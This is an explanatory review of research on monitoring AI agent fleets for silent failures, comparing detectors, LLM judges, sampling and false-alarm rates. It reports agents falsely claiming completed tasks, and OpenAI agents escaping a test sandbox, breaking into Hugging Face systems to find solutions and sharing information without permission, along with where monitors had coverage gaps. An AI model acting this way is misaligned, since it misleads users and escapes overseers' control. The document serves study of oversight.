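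Training the detector takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor. Solomon and colleagues found that it usually does not need retraining after small changes to a task's wording, but does after a tool is replaced. Finding 2,000 correct runs for each retraining is harder. The researchers could simulate theirs, but a company running a live fleet would have to use real runs. If 5% of those were undetected silent failures, the detector would learn to treat 100 failures as normal work.

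### SentinelAgent: a graph of permitted interactions

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from what each agent is supposed to do, so it needs no data from past runs. It represents a team of agents as a graph, where each agent or tool is a node and each message or tool call is an edge connecting one node to another. Before the run, the graph contains all the connections that the system's design allows. During the run, a monitor powered by a language model adds what actually happens and looks for problems at three levels.

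The reviewing agent treats the fleet as a graph. It checks whether each node, or agent, keeps to its role, so it could flag a customer-service agent that calls a tool reserved for accounting. It checks the edges, which are messages and calls between agents, and could flag a message in which one agent changes the amount of a refund without authority. It also checks paths, looking for chains of steps that go wrong together although each step seems acceptable.

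Following the whole path from agent to agent matters most for silent failures. In Bai and colleagues' file-reading task, the planning agent left out the safe folder, and the two agents after it both kept to their roles. A monitor that followed the whole path could find where the requirement was dropped, if it had the original task to compare with.

Teams of agents that always work in the same order are easier to check, because any departure from that order stands out. When a central agent decides as it goes along who does what, the workflow differs from run to run, so the monitor has to judge the plan as well as the steps.

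The graph would not catch the kettle failure, because every agent did its job and every connection was permitted. It is hard to say how often SentinelAgent misses other failures or raises false alarms, because He and colleagues tried it only on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents, and left larger benchmarks for later. Unlike LumiMAS, SentinelAgent can also step in during the run, for example by rewriting a message.

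### Before an action or after it

A monitor that approves actions before they take effect can prevent damage, whereas one that reads the transcript afterwards can only limit it. However, waiting for approval slows the agent down. If a judge takes 8 seconds to approve each tool call, a run with 30 calls takes four minutes longer. A false alarm in a later review wastes a reviewer's time, but one raised before an action holds up sound work and annoys the person waiting for it.

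OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a compromise called auto-review, described in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A second model checks only the tool calls that need elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. Google DeepMind also divides actions by risk in its roadmap for controlling the agents that Google uses internally, which Shah and Flynn (2026) summarise in *Securing the future of AI agents*. Low-risk, reversible actions get a delayed review, and high-risk ones need a monitor that can block them in real time. The roadmap's response levels include delayed alerts, access control and the ability to shut an agent down, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

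This division makes sense for harmful actions, but many silent failures are actions that never happened, like the phantom refund in Advani's airline case. If the agent never called the refund tool, a monitor that approves tool calls has nothing to inspect. The last chance to prevent the harm is to check the final message before the customer receives it. Similarly, a report with a wrong figure should be checked before somebody relies on it, which may be hours after the run.

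A monitor that checks actions one at a time can also miss a sequence that is unacceptable as a whole. OpenAI found this problem with its long-running model, which could work on its own for hours or days. Individual steps looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result. The model's recall of its instructions also got worse as runs grew longer. OpenAI paused internal use, then built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor detects a possible boundary violation, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

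OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. The replays did not exactly reproduce the original situations, so the model did not always attempt the same thing. OpenAI has since tuned the system to interrupt people less, but it has not published how often the interruptions were unnecessary.

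### Every run or a sample

For common faults, a sample is enough. If a fault affects a share *p* of all runs, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If an operator has 10,000 runs a day and examines a random 300 of them, the sample has a 95% chance of containing a fault that affects 1% of runs. For a fault that affects one run in a thousand, the chance is 26% in a day and about 88% over a week.

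A sample can reveal a fault without identifying everyone it affects. About 100 customers had the more common problem that day, and the sample contained about three of them. The others get help only if someone recognises the pattern and searches for similar cases. Sampling is therefore suited to estimating how often something goes wrong, but a shop that wants to correct individual refunds has to check them all. It can do both by running inexpensive checks on every run and giving an investigating agent the flagged runs plus a random sample of the rest.

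Coverage, the share of all runs that a monitor examines, also limits how many failures it can catch. If failures are equally common in the monitored and unmonitored runs, then

recall over the fleet = coverage × recall on the monitored runs.

A monitor that reads 40% of a fleet's runs and catches 90% of the failures in them catches 36% of the fleet's failures. A better model could raise this to 40% at most, whereas running the same monitor on every run would raise it to 90%.

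Google DeepMind measures its monitoring by coverage, recall and time to response, but Shah and Flynn publish no values for any of them. They report that a prototype has analysed a million tasks by coding agents, but coverage can't be calculated without the total number of tasks. The prototype reads the records afterwards, classifies suspicious events and passes them to people. Most events flagged so far came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, which suggests a more ordinary use for the plan than the defence against rogue agents that Kahn (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*. The work has also helped Google build a live monitor that can respond to problems such as accidental deletion of data by its Gemini Spark agent.

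### The evaluations that the monitor did not cover

The equation above is too optimistic if failures are concentrated in unmonitored runs. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions to the test tasks.

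OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but according to its technical report, these had focused on internal coding work rather than on research workloads such as this evaluation. The evaluation also ran without the safeguards customers' agents have, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the problem, and it connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been at least nine days before the 19 July alert.

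The claim is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI itself and concerns a system the company revised and expanded after the incident. OpenAI's researchers also say that hindsight made them better at finding this type of behaviour. It would be surprising if the new monitor missed the case that prompted its expansion. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised in those weeks, which matters because its alerts would have woken people at night.

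Monitoring has gaps in coverage, and OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* commits the company to stronger monitoring at all stages of training. An operator that can't extend coverage so quickly could begin with tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared information without permission. In a shop, the equivalent might be requests that the agent lacks the right tool to handle.

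More coverage might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had already received warnings. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and found the message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Incident response leaders did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

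Investigating afterwards also took specialists' time. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI also ran its own inquiry.

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. The June run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless someone could show that it was safe. Each unresolved false alarm now interrupts research, so the monitor's precision matters more than before.

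## Why AI reviewers miss failures that look like success

OpenAI's alerts and pauses take effect only after a monitor raises an alarm. A false success often raises none, because the agent reports that the task is complete and the transcript looks much like that of a successful run. Advani, whose study supplied the phantom airline refund, tested how well AI reviewers notice false successes and concluded that language models do this poorly and that a simple trained classifier does much better. The evidence that language models are poor judges is fairly strong, but the headline figures overstate the case for the classifier, because it had help that most operators could not provide.

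### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these runs, agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. As in τ-bench, a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed.

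Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases that signal failure or an unresolved task, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". Advani classified runs with only completion phrases as false successes, those with only the second kind as honest failures, and those with both or neither as ambiguous.

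| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. False successes make up about 10% of all runs in the airline and the shop, and 0.4% in telecoms.

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so it can test an agent's claim to have fixed a phone. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims. That is plausible, but there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

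The share of false successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it acts. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

A second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and music. Some of these agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani could identify false claims without searching for phrases. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent claimed success. That share is a poor guide to how current agents behave, because it leaves out runs that ended without a status and the agents used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

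The tau2-bench labels are reasonably accurate about what the agent's message said. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them. However, the search does not check whether the message is true. If an agent cancels a booking that the policy protects and truthfully reports the cancellation, the run counts as a false success because it failed and the message contains a completion phrase. This is still a silent failure, but a monitor that compared the message with the database would find no mismatch.

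### Five judges and six ways of asking

Advani used five language models as judges, gave them a test set split almost evenly between false and true successes, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge answered yes or no and stated its confidence, and the two were combined into a score for each run. Advani tried five prompts, which differed in what the judge read and how it was told to assess the run. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

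| Judge | Full transcript | Without last message | With checklist | Without any agent messages | Turn by turn | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
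| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

With about 200 runs, luck alone could move an AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction, so most of these results are indistinguishable from random guessing, and most of the differences between prompts are too small to mean much. All five judges are much weaker than the strongest models of autumn 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, did best, so a current model might do better.

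The results with the task specification are the most surprising, because the judge only had to compare the expected actions with the actual ones. Shortened transcripts may be one reason. Advani cut each tool call to 200 characters and each result to 300 when preparing transcripts for the trained classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened text, they may sometimes have lacked the details that determined whether a run succeeded.

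Advani thinks judges miss these failures because they mistake confident language for evidence of completion. In support, three of the judges rated false successes as more complete than honest failures by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although both groups had failed. But a sensible judge would also rate honest failures lower, because an agent's admission that it could not do something is good evidence that it did not do it.

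Removing the agent's last message is a better test of whether confident language misleads judges. Four of the five judges improved, by less than 0.08, and the other got slightly worse. With all of the agent's messages removed, no judge scored above 0.61. The judges did almost as badly without the confident language, though it may well mislead them. They mostly seem to have had trouble telling from the customer's requests and the tool results whether the agent had made the right changes.

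The AppWorld result, where the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54, adds very little evidence. That test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. The judges again had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would therefore have given all 200 runs the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The judges also saw only the names of the calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, and not the data the calls returned.

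Advani argues that on AppWorld the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. Length is an unreliable sign. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 51 calls on average, against 34 for those that admitted failure. On the easiest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success made fewer calls, 23 against 37. But the test included no successes, so it can't show that judges rely on length when they look for failures.

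### The judge that checked every step and accepted the promise

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a controlled experiment on what judges overlook, using a simulated customer-support desk where a fixed script always handles the request correctly. A program then copied these runs and put exactly one fault into each copy. The set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six types of fault.

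Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, or refunded the wrong amount. A judge that saw only the request and the reply had no way to detect these faults, because it read the same text as for the clean run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Recall reported without the false-positive rate can therefore make a judge look competent when it detects nothing.

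The same model, Qwen2.5 14B, did far better when it could read every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, which is a very good result for a small and fairly old model. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

The judge did badly when the steps were correct and only the reply was wrong. In 50 runs the program added an invented sentence to an otherwise accurate reply, and the judge passed 41 of them. In one of these, the customer was told that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but no cancellation appears anywhere else in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found each one correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

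Even the nine catches are less impressive than they look, because eight were of the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. The program used four different sentences. The judge caught the apology all eight times but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts. Asking it to concentrate on the reply, with all the steps still in view, made no clear difference. Taking a majority vote of three attempts didn't either, because in 32 of the 42 runs that the vote missed, the judge hadn't raised a flag in any attempt.

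This supports a narrower version of Advani's explanation. A judge can follow a procedure closely and still fail to check whether the transcript supports each claim in the reply. A separate check that lists every claimed action and looks for the matching tool call might fix this. Mohammadi did not test one, so its benefit is only a reasonable guess.

Artificial faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi used the same model as the agent in 60 further runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of them, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted. In the seven it missed, the agent only looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. These cases are close to what false successes look like in practice, although 13 failures from one small model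 can't establish a rate.

### Where the trained detector got its advantage

Advani's trained detector counts the words and word pairs in a transcript and uses XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to learn which ones correlate with false success.

The detector caught 72% of false successes while flagging 10% of runs, and the best judge caught 13%, but the detector's test set had a much lower base rate of false successes. On its own test set, the judge also flagged about 8% of the sound runs. From these rates, we can estimate that if the judge flagged 10% of runs on the detector's set, where the base rate was 7%, it would catch roughly 15% of false successes. Its precision would fall from 58% to about 11%, compared with the detector's 50%. The judge therefore still does much worse than the detector after correcting for the base rate.

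The detector's 72% is harder to trust. It learned from thousands of labelled runs, whereas the judges had no examples. Its test also seems to have been easier, because it had probably trained on other runs of the same tasks. When Advani kept the test tasks out of the training data, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The recall and precision figures imply an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the first figure. Testing on familiar tasks may be acceptable for a business that gets the same requests every day, but it would overstate how well the detector works anywhere else.

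The mixture of domains helped the detector too. Telecoms supplied 44% of the successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes. A rule that used only the domain, and rated every airline and shop run as more likely to be a false success than every telecoms run, would reach an AUROC of 0.71 on the combined data. Advani balanced the judges' test set across domains, so domain differences could help the judges less. The detector again scored 0.83 on that set, so the domain can't explain its whole lead over them, unless some of those runs were also in its training data.

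The detector's performance mostly does not come from learning the phrases that Advani used to label the runs. Removing its 30 most important words and phrases barely changed the result, and it still reached 0.92 without the agent's last message. But a detector that partly recognises the domain or the task would pass both checks.

Performance in a new domain matters more to an operator with no labelled failures. Detectors tested on the airline or the shop, with no training examples from that domain, scored 0.66 to 0.70, barely ahead of the best judge at 0.64. Adding 100 labelled examples per class from the new domain raised a simple linear detector to 0.83, but the same examples lowered XGBoost, the method behind the 72%, to 0.54. If a tenth of runs are false successes, someone has to check about 1,000 runs to find the 100 needed for training.

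A run's wording can also change even when the business stays the same. Naagarajan and Streif tested a different kind of text monitor, which measures how far a run's wording is from that of known successes. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when another model played the customer. A detector trained on wording probably needs new labels whenever the operator changes models.

Even so, the detector takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for a judge, and it catches some false successes that the judge misses. An operator with labelled failures could sensibly use it to choose which runs to examine first. Advani recommends it for this purpose, but not as a replacement for checking the system.

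### Notes that never reached the gate

The judges in these experiments worked on benchmark data. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined a judge built into a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. They tested it for a coffee brand in Singapore whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills the cart and places the order once the customer has confirmed it. A program generated the conversations, which had five to nine customer messages each and were weighted towards awkward situations such as cancellations and complicated diets.

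The product had an automated quality gate that passed or failed each conversation. Human reviewers read the full transcripts to see what the gate had missed. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. That is 22%, although with only nine problems the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed all 100, and the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

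Zhang and colleagues report that the automated review did best when a single message was enough to reveal the error.

| Error | What the reviewer has to read | How often the automated review caught it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic | One reply | Sometimes |
| A reply in the wrong language | One reply | Sometimes |
| An invented price | One reply and the contents of the cart | Rarely |
| An item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Rarely |
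| An order placed without a clear confirmation, or not placed after one | Several turns | Very rarely |
| "Confirm my order" applied to the wrong proposal | The whole conversation | Almost never |

In one conversation, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte, then tells the agent to confirm the order. A reviewer who reads only the last exchange can't tell what the customer is confirming. In another conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming a cart. The agent should check the cart for dairy before placing the order, and a polite final reply doesn't show whether it did.

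The product's logs show that the judge noticed more than the one problem in five that the title suggests. The judge could add a note about a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the confirmation or the cart, which are the errors across turns that it supposedly could not see. But its scoring form had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice.

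Filing them correctly would not have helped, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, and all 220 conversations passed. The gate therefore caused the recall of zero in the 100-conversation batch, and a perfect judge would not have changed it. A gate that flags nothing also gives no basis for estimating the true failure rate.

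Connecting the judge's notes to the gate would probably have caused many false alarms. The judge wrote notes about 57% of the conversations, but when two human reviewers independently labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). The samples may differ, and Zhang and colleagues point out that careful human readers miss defects too. The judge's own recall and precision remain unknown because Zhang and colleagues did not match its notes with the reviewers' findings.

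### Loops stand out and omissions do not

Some monitors ignore the content of messages and look at how long a run took and which tools the agent called in what order. The published results for these monitors seem much better. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report accuracies of up to 98% in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They trained several standard classifiers on 16 features of each run, such as the number of steps, tools and tokens. The runs came from two teams of agents built at IBM Research, one that analyses the stock market and one that researches and writes texts.

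The paper reports 4,275 runs for the stock assistant and 894 for the writing assistant. The first total seems to be a typo for 4,725, which is the sum of its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs and also fits the reported accuracy. Anomalies make up 62% of the stock assistant's runs and 64% of the writing assistant's, so a monitor that flagged every run would be more than 60% accurate.

In the test on the writing assistant, the best classifier was 95% accurate. It caught 85 of 86 anomalies and wrongly flagged six of 49 normal runs. If only 5% of runs were anomalous, the same error rates would mean that only about 30% of the runs it flagged were real anomalies. For the stock assistant's classifier, that share would be about 93%, because it wrongly flagged only one of about 270 normal runs.

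The labels are a more serious problem than the class balance. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if an agent or tool appeared more than once, if the log contained an error, or if the run left the path an expert had set for that request. Several of the classifiers' input features, such as the number of tool calls and of distinct steps, measure nearly the same things, so much of what the classifiers learned was the labelling rule itself. That rule doesn't consider whether the answer is correct, so a run can be labelled normal when the agent follows the expected path but reports a wrong figure, and anomalous when it repeats a search and gets the right answer.

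On the stock assistant, the best classifier and a second method missed the same 13 anomalies. The typical missed run was short and took a wrong turn without loops or logged errors. Pathak and colleagues describe these few cases as strong examples of silent failures, so the method did worst on the kind of failure named in the paper's title.

Naagarajan and Streif show how much harder the task becomes when such runs are the majority. Their main test used 660 τ-bench runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in only 64. In 89% of the failures, the agent stopped without ever having done anything that put the goal out of reach. In a typical example from a larger version of the model, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred them to a human without making the required change to the reservation. The run had four steps, no tool errors and a courteous ending.

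An omission like this adds nothing unusual to the run, so the run's shape barely changes. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.74. In the shop, failed runs were slightly shorter, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.46. Only 27% of the failures contained any repeated tool calls, compared with 14% of the successes. A detector for unusual transitions between tools, an idea borrowed from SentinelAgent, reached an AUROC of 0.62.

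The best single signal came from the activations of the agent's model, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far these lay from the activations of successful runs. This distance had an AUROC of 0.79 overall but only 0.62 for failures without any tool error. Operators who use a model through a provider's interface usually can't obtain its activations.

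An LLM judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with a single prompt, called 99% of the runs failures, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.43, where 0.5 is chance. One reason is that some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite transfer as a run where the agent failed to take a needed action. To tell them apart, the judge would have to work out from the policy whether the agent could have helped.

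Most failures in this study are transfers to a human, where the customer at least knows that the job is unfinished, so the results do not apply directly to false successes. But a phantom refund is also a normal run except for a missing tool call, and a monitor that checks only the shape of the run would have the same trouble detecting it.

### Better reading or a look at the system

The judges in Advani's tests could not query the database, but this does little to excuse their poor results on the airline and shop tasks. In those tasks, only the agent can change the database, and it does so through tool calls that appear in the transcript. A careful reader with the complete transcript could therefore work out the database's final state. For example, if the agent claims to have issued a refund but the transcript shows no refund call, the claim is false.

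A better reviewer could catch many other failures. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies cases in which judges approved a phone-operating agent's failed run. Sometimes the judge accepted a screen that only resembled the right one. In other cases the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". A reviewer can often spot partial work and ignored conditions by checking the request item by item. The 200 faults that Mohammadi's judge caught suggest that even a modest model can do this kind of checking when it has a written procedure.

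Access to the system matters most when the transcript does not contain the result. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read the transcript with judges that could also use tools to inspect the final state or search the web. It used 516 runs and measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tools raised the score of the small model GPT-5-mini from 59 to 72 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67 and GPT-5 scored 61.

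These scores are less impressive than they seem. If half of the runs are successes and F1 measures how well the judge identifies them, a judge that approved every run would score 67. Access to the system clearly helped, but even the investigating agents were far from reliable.

The gains also varied widely by type of task. GPT-5-mini gained 18 to 31 points on office documents but only 2 on databases. This is probably because a database agent's transcript already contains its commands and their results, whereas a list of mouse clicks shows little of what a presentation looks like afterwards. More rounds of inspection also helped, but more reasoning before the verdict did not consistently help.

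When the transcript is consistent and only another system's records contradict the agent's claim, as with the kettle refund, a monitor can catch the failure only by checking those records.

Checking the result is useful only if the monitor knows what the result should be. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that checked the application's state against a definition of the correct result for each task agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge working from the agent's actions and screenshots agreed on 95. For refunds, a simple rule that matches each claim to a completed payment would catch the phantom refund and kettle cases more dependably than any judge tested so far. Catching forbidden actions that the agent reports truthfully still requires a reader who compares the action with the request and the policy.

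## Where false-positive findings come from and how they are reduced

Monitors also report faults in sound work. The Mistral judge that classified 99% of Naagarajan and Streif's runs as failures is an extreme case. False findings are common in AI code review too. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested automated reviewers on real pull requests (proposed code changes). Four of the techniques had a precision below 10%, and one pairing of technique and model produced more than seven false findings per pull request.

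### Four meanings of "false alarm"

When a person dismisses a finding as a false alarm, the monitor may have done any of four things.

| What the monitor reported | Example from a refund run | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| An invented fact | "The agent refunded $86." The transcript and the payment records both show $68. | The record |
| A true observation wrongly called a fault | "The agent did not ask a manager." It didn't, but the policy requires approval only above $500. | The policy |
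| A real but trivial fault | "The agent looked up the same order twice." It did, and the refund was correct. | A decision about what is worth reporting |
| A case on which competent people disagree | "The agent refunded a used kettle." The policy allows returns in "reasonable condition". | A clearer policy, if anything |

Strictly, only invented facts and misjudged observations are false-positive findings, but researchers often count all four kinds of finding together. This choice can greatly change a monitor's measured precision. Suppose a monitor reports 100 findings, of which 20 are serious faults, 40 are trivial, 10 are disputed and 30 are wrong. Its precision is 20% if only the serious faults count as true positives, 60% if the trivial ones also count, and 70% if the disputed ones do too.

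*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code, using the main reason in each. In 48%, the reason was a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13% cited a supposed boundary error (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most"), and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the explanations described serious faults that did not exist. Jin and Chen asked the models only whether the code met the requirement, so trivial complaints are probably more common in open-ended reviews.

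### Why monitors report problems that do not exist

Sometimes the prompt assumes there is a problem. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a reviewer whose prompt asked for a critical review and told the model to "include only things to improve". If the code needs no improvement, the model has no correct answer to give. Ericsson's experts read the model's reviews of ten pieces of company code. They liked some of the suggestions, such as more meaningful variable names, but found others irrelevant or completely wrong. The trial did not include a neutral prompt, so it can't show how many of the bad suggestions were caused by the wording.

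Jin and Chen did compare prompts. They gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and did not let the models run the code. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain and fix any code it rejected. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct solutions (26%) with the simplest prompt and 120 (73%) with the longest. The number of faulty solutions it accepted fell from four to none. On a larger set, wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451 while accepted faults fell from 19 to almost none. The longer prompt therefore cost roughly 14 to 19 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught. (Jin and Chen call these wrong rejections "false negatives", because they treat correct code as the positive class.)

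The effect was smaller in other models. On the same 164 tasks, wrong rejections rose from 26% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 26% to 34% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o is old, and current models may be less affected. Still, an operator who asks a monitor to explain every failure and propose a remedy should measure how that changes the false-positive rate.

Vague criteria cause false findings even when the prompt is neutral. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes two judges from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students. One judge looked for excessive praise, and one of its criteria was three or more phrases of praise in a short span, so it flagged replies that praised a student's paragraph for good reasons and then corrected it. The other looked for "shallow" answers and flagged 55% of a test set.

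Missing context also causes false positives. *VulAgent* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that reported five security faults in a sound function from libevent, a software library. A second check found that all five relied on overly broad assumptions about the inputs, and that an attacker could not exploit any of them. In a refund run, a monitor that sees the transcript but not the policy has to guess which steps were required. The missing fact can also be hard to find. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) reports that several agents confirmed a supposed defect in the C++ standard that was a deliberate decision, documented only in a proposal's change log.

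Incentives also contribute to false positives. Bug bounties pay people for reporting security flaws, and people can use a model to write unfounded reports with almost no effort. According to Agarwal, the data-transfer project curl closed its bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. An operator creates a similar incentive by choosing the monitor with the most findings, or by testing monitors only on failed runs, where a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score.

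### Twenty checks on every run

Many good checks can add up to a bad monitor. Suppose a monitor applies 20 checks to each run, and each check wrongly flags 2% of sound runs. If the checks err independently, the share of sound runs that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

If the checks are independent, about 316 of the 950 sound runs in the earlier example would go to review. The number depends on how much the checks' errors overlap. If all the checks wrongly flag the same runs, 2% of sound runs go to review, and if no two checks wrongly flag the same run, 40% do. To keep the total at 2% with independent checks, each one could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of sound runs.

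MagicSchool tested 21 judges, each looking for one kind of fault, on 2,482 AI replies to invented but realistic requests. Individual judges flagged between 0.04% and 55% of the replies. Overall, 2,086 replies (84%) received at least one flag, close to the figure of about 87% that those rates would produce if the judges were independent.

### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool's judges read replies after the products have sent them, and analysts use the flags to decide what to change in the products. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined all the flagged failures and did not confirm 94% of them. When the vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and analysts had to spend time establishing that only the measurement had changed.

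Rohlfs and colleagues tried different models for each judge and kept the one that worked best. For most judges, they also required several runs of the same model, up to five, to agree before a flag reached the main queue. Checking stopped as soon as one run passed the reply, so sound replies usually needed only one run. Cases where the runs disagreed went into a separate record.

The third change was to the written criteria. Ten judges can now fail a reply only if the fault is unambiguous, and six only if it dominates the reply. Eleven must assess the whole reply instead of failing it on any one item in a list. The praise judge can now fail a reply only if it can quote the fault, the fault is obvious on a careful first reading, and praise is the main substance of the reply. Five phrases of praise still count as evidence but are no longer enough to fail a reply on their own.

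The team tested the new versions on the same 2,482 replies and on 570 synthetic failures that it had written to be severe and obvious.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags in total | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that an audit confirmed as real | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

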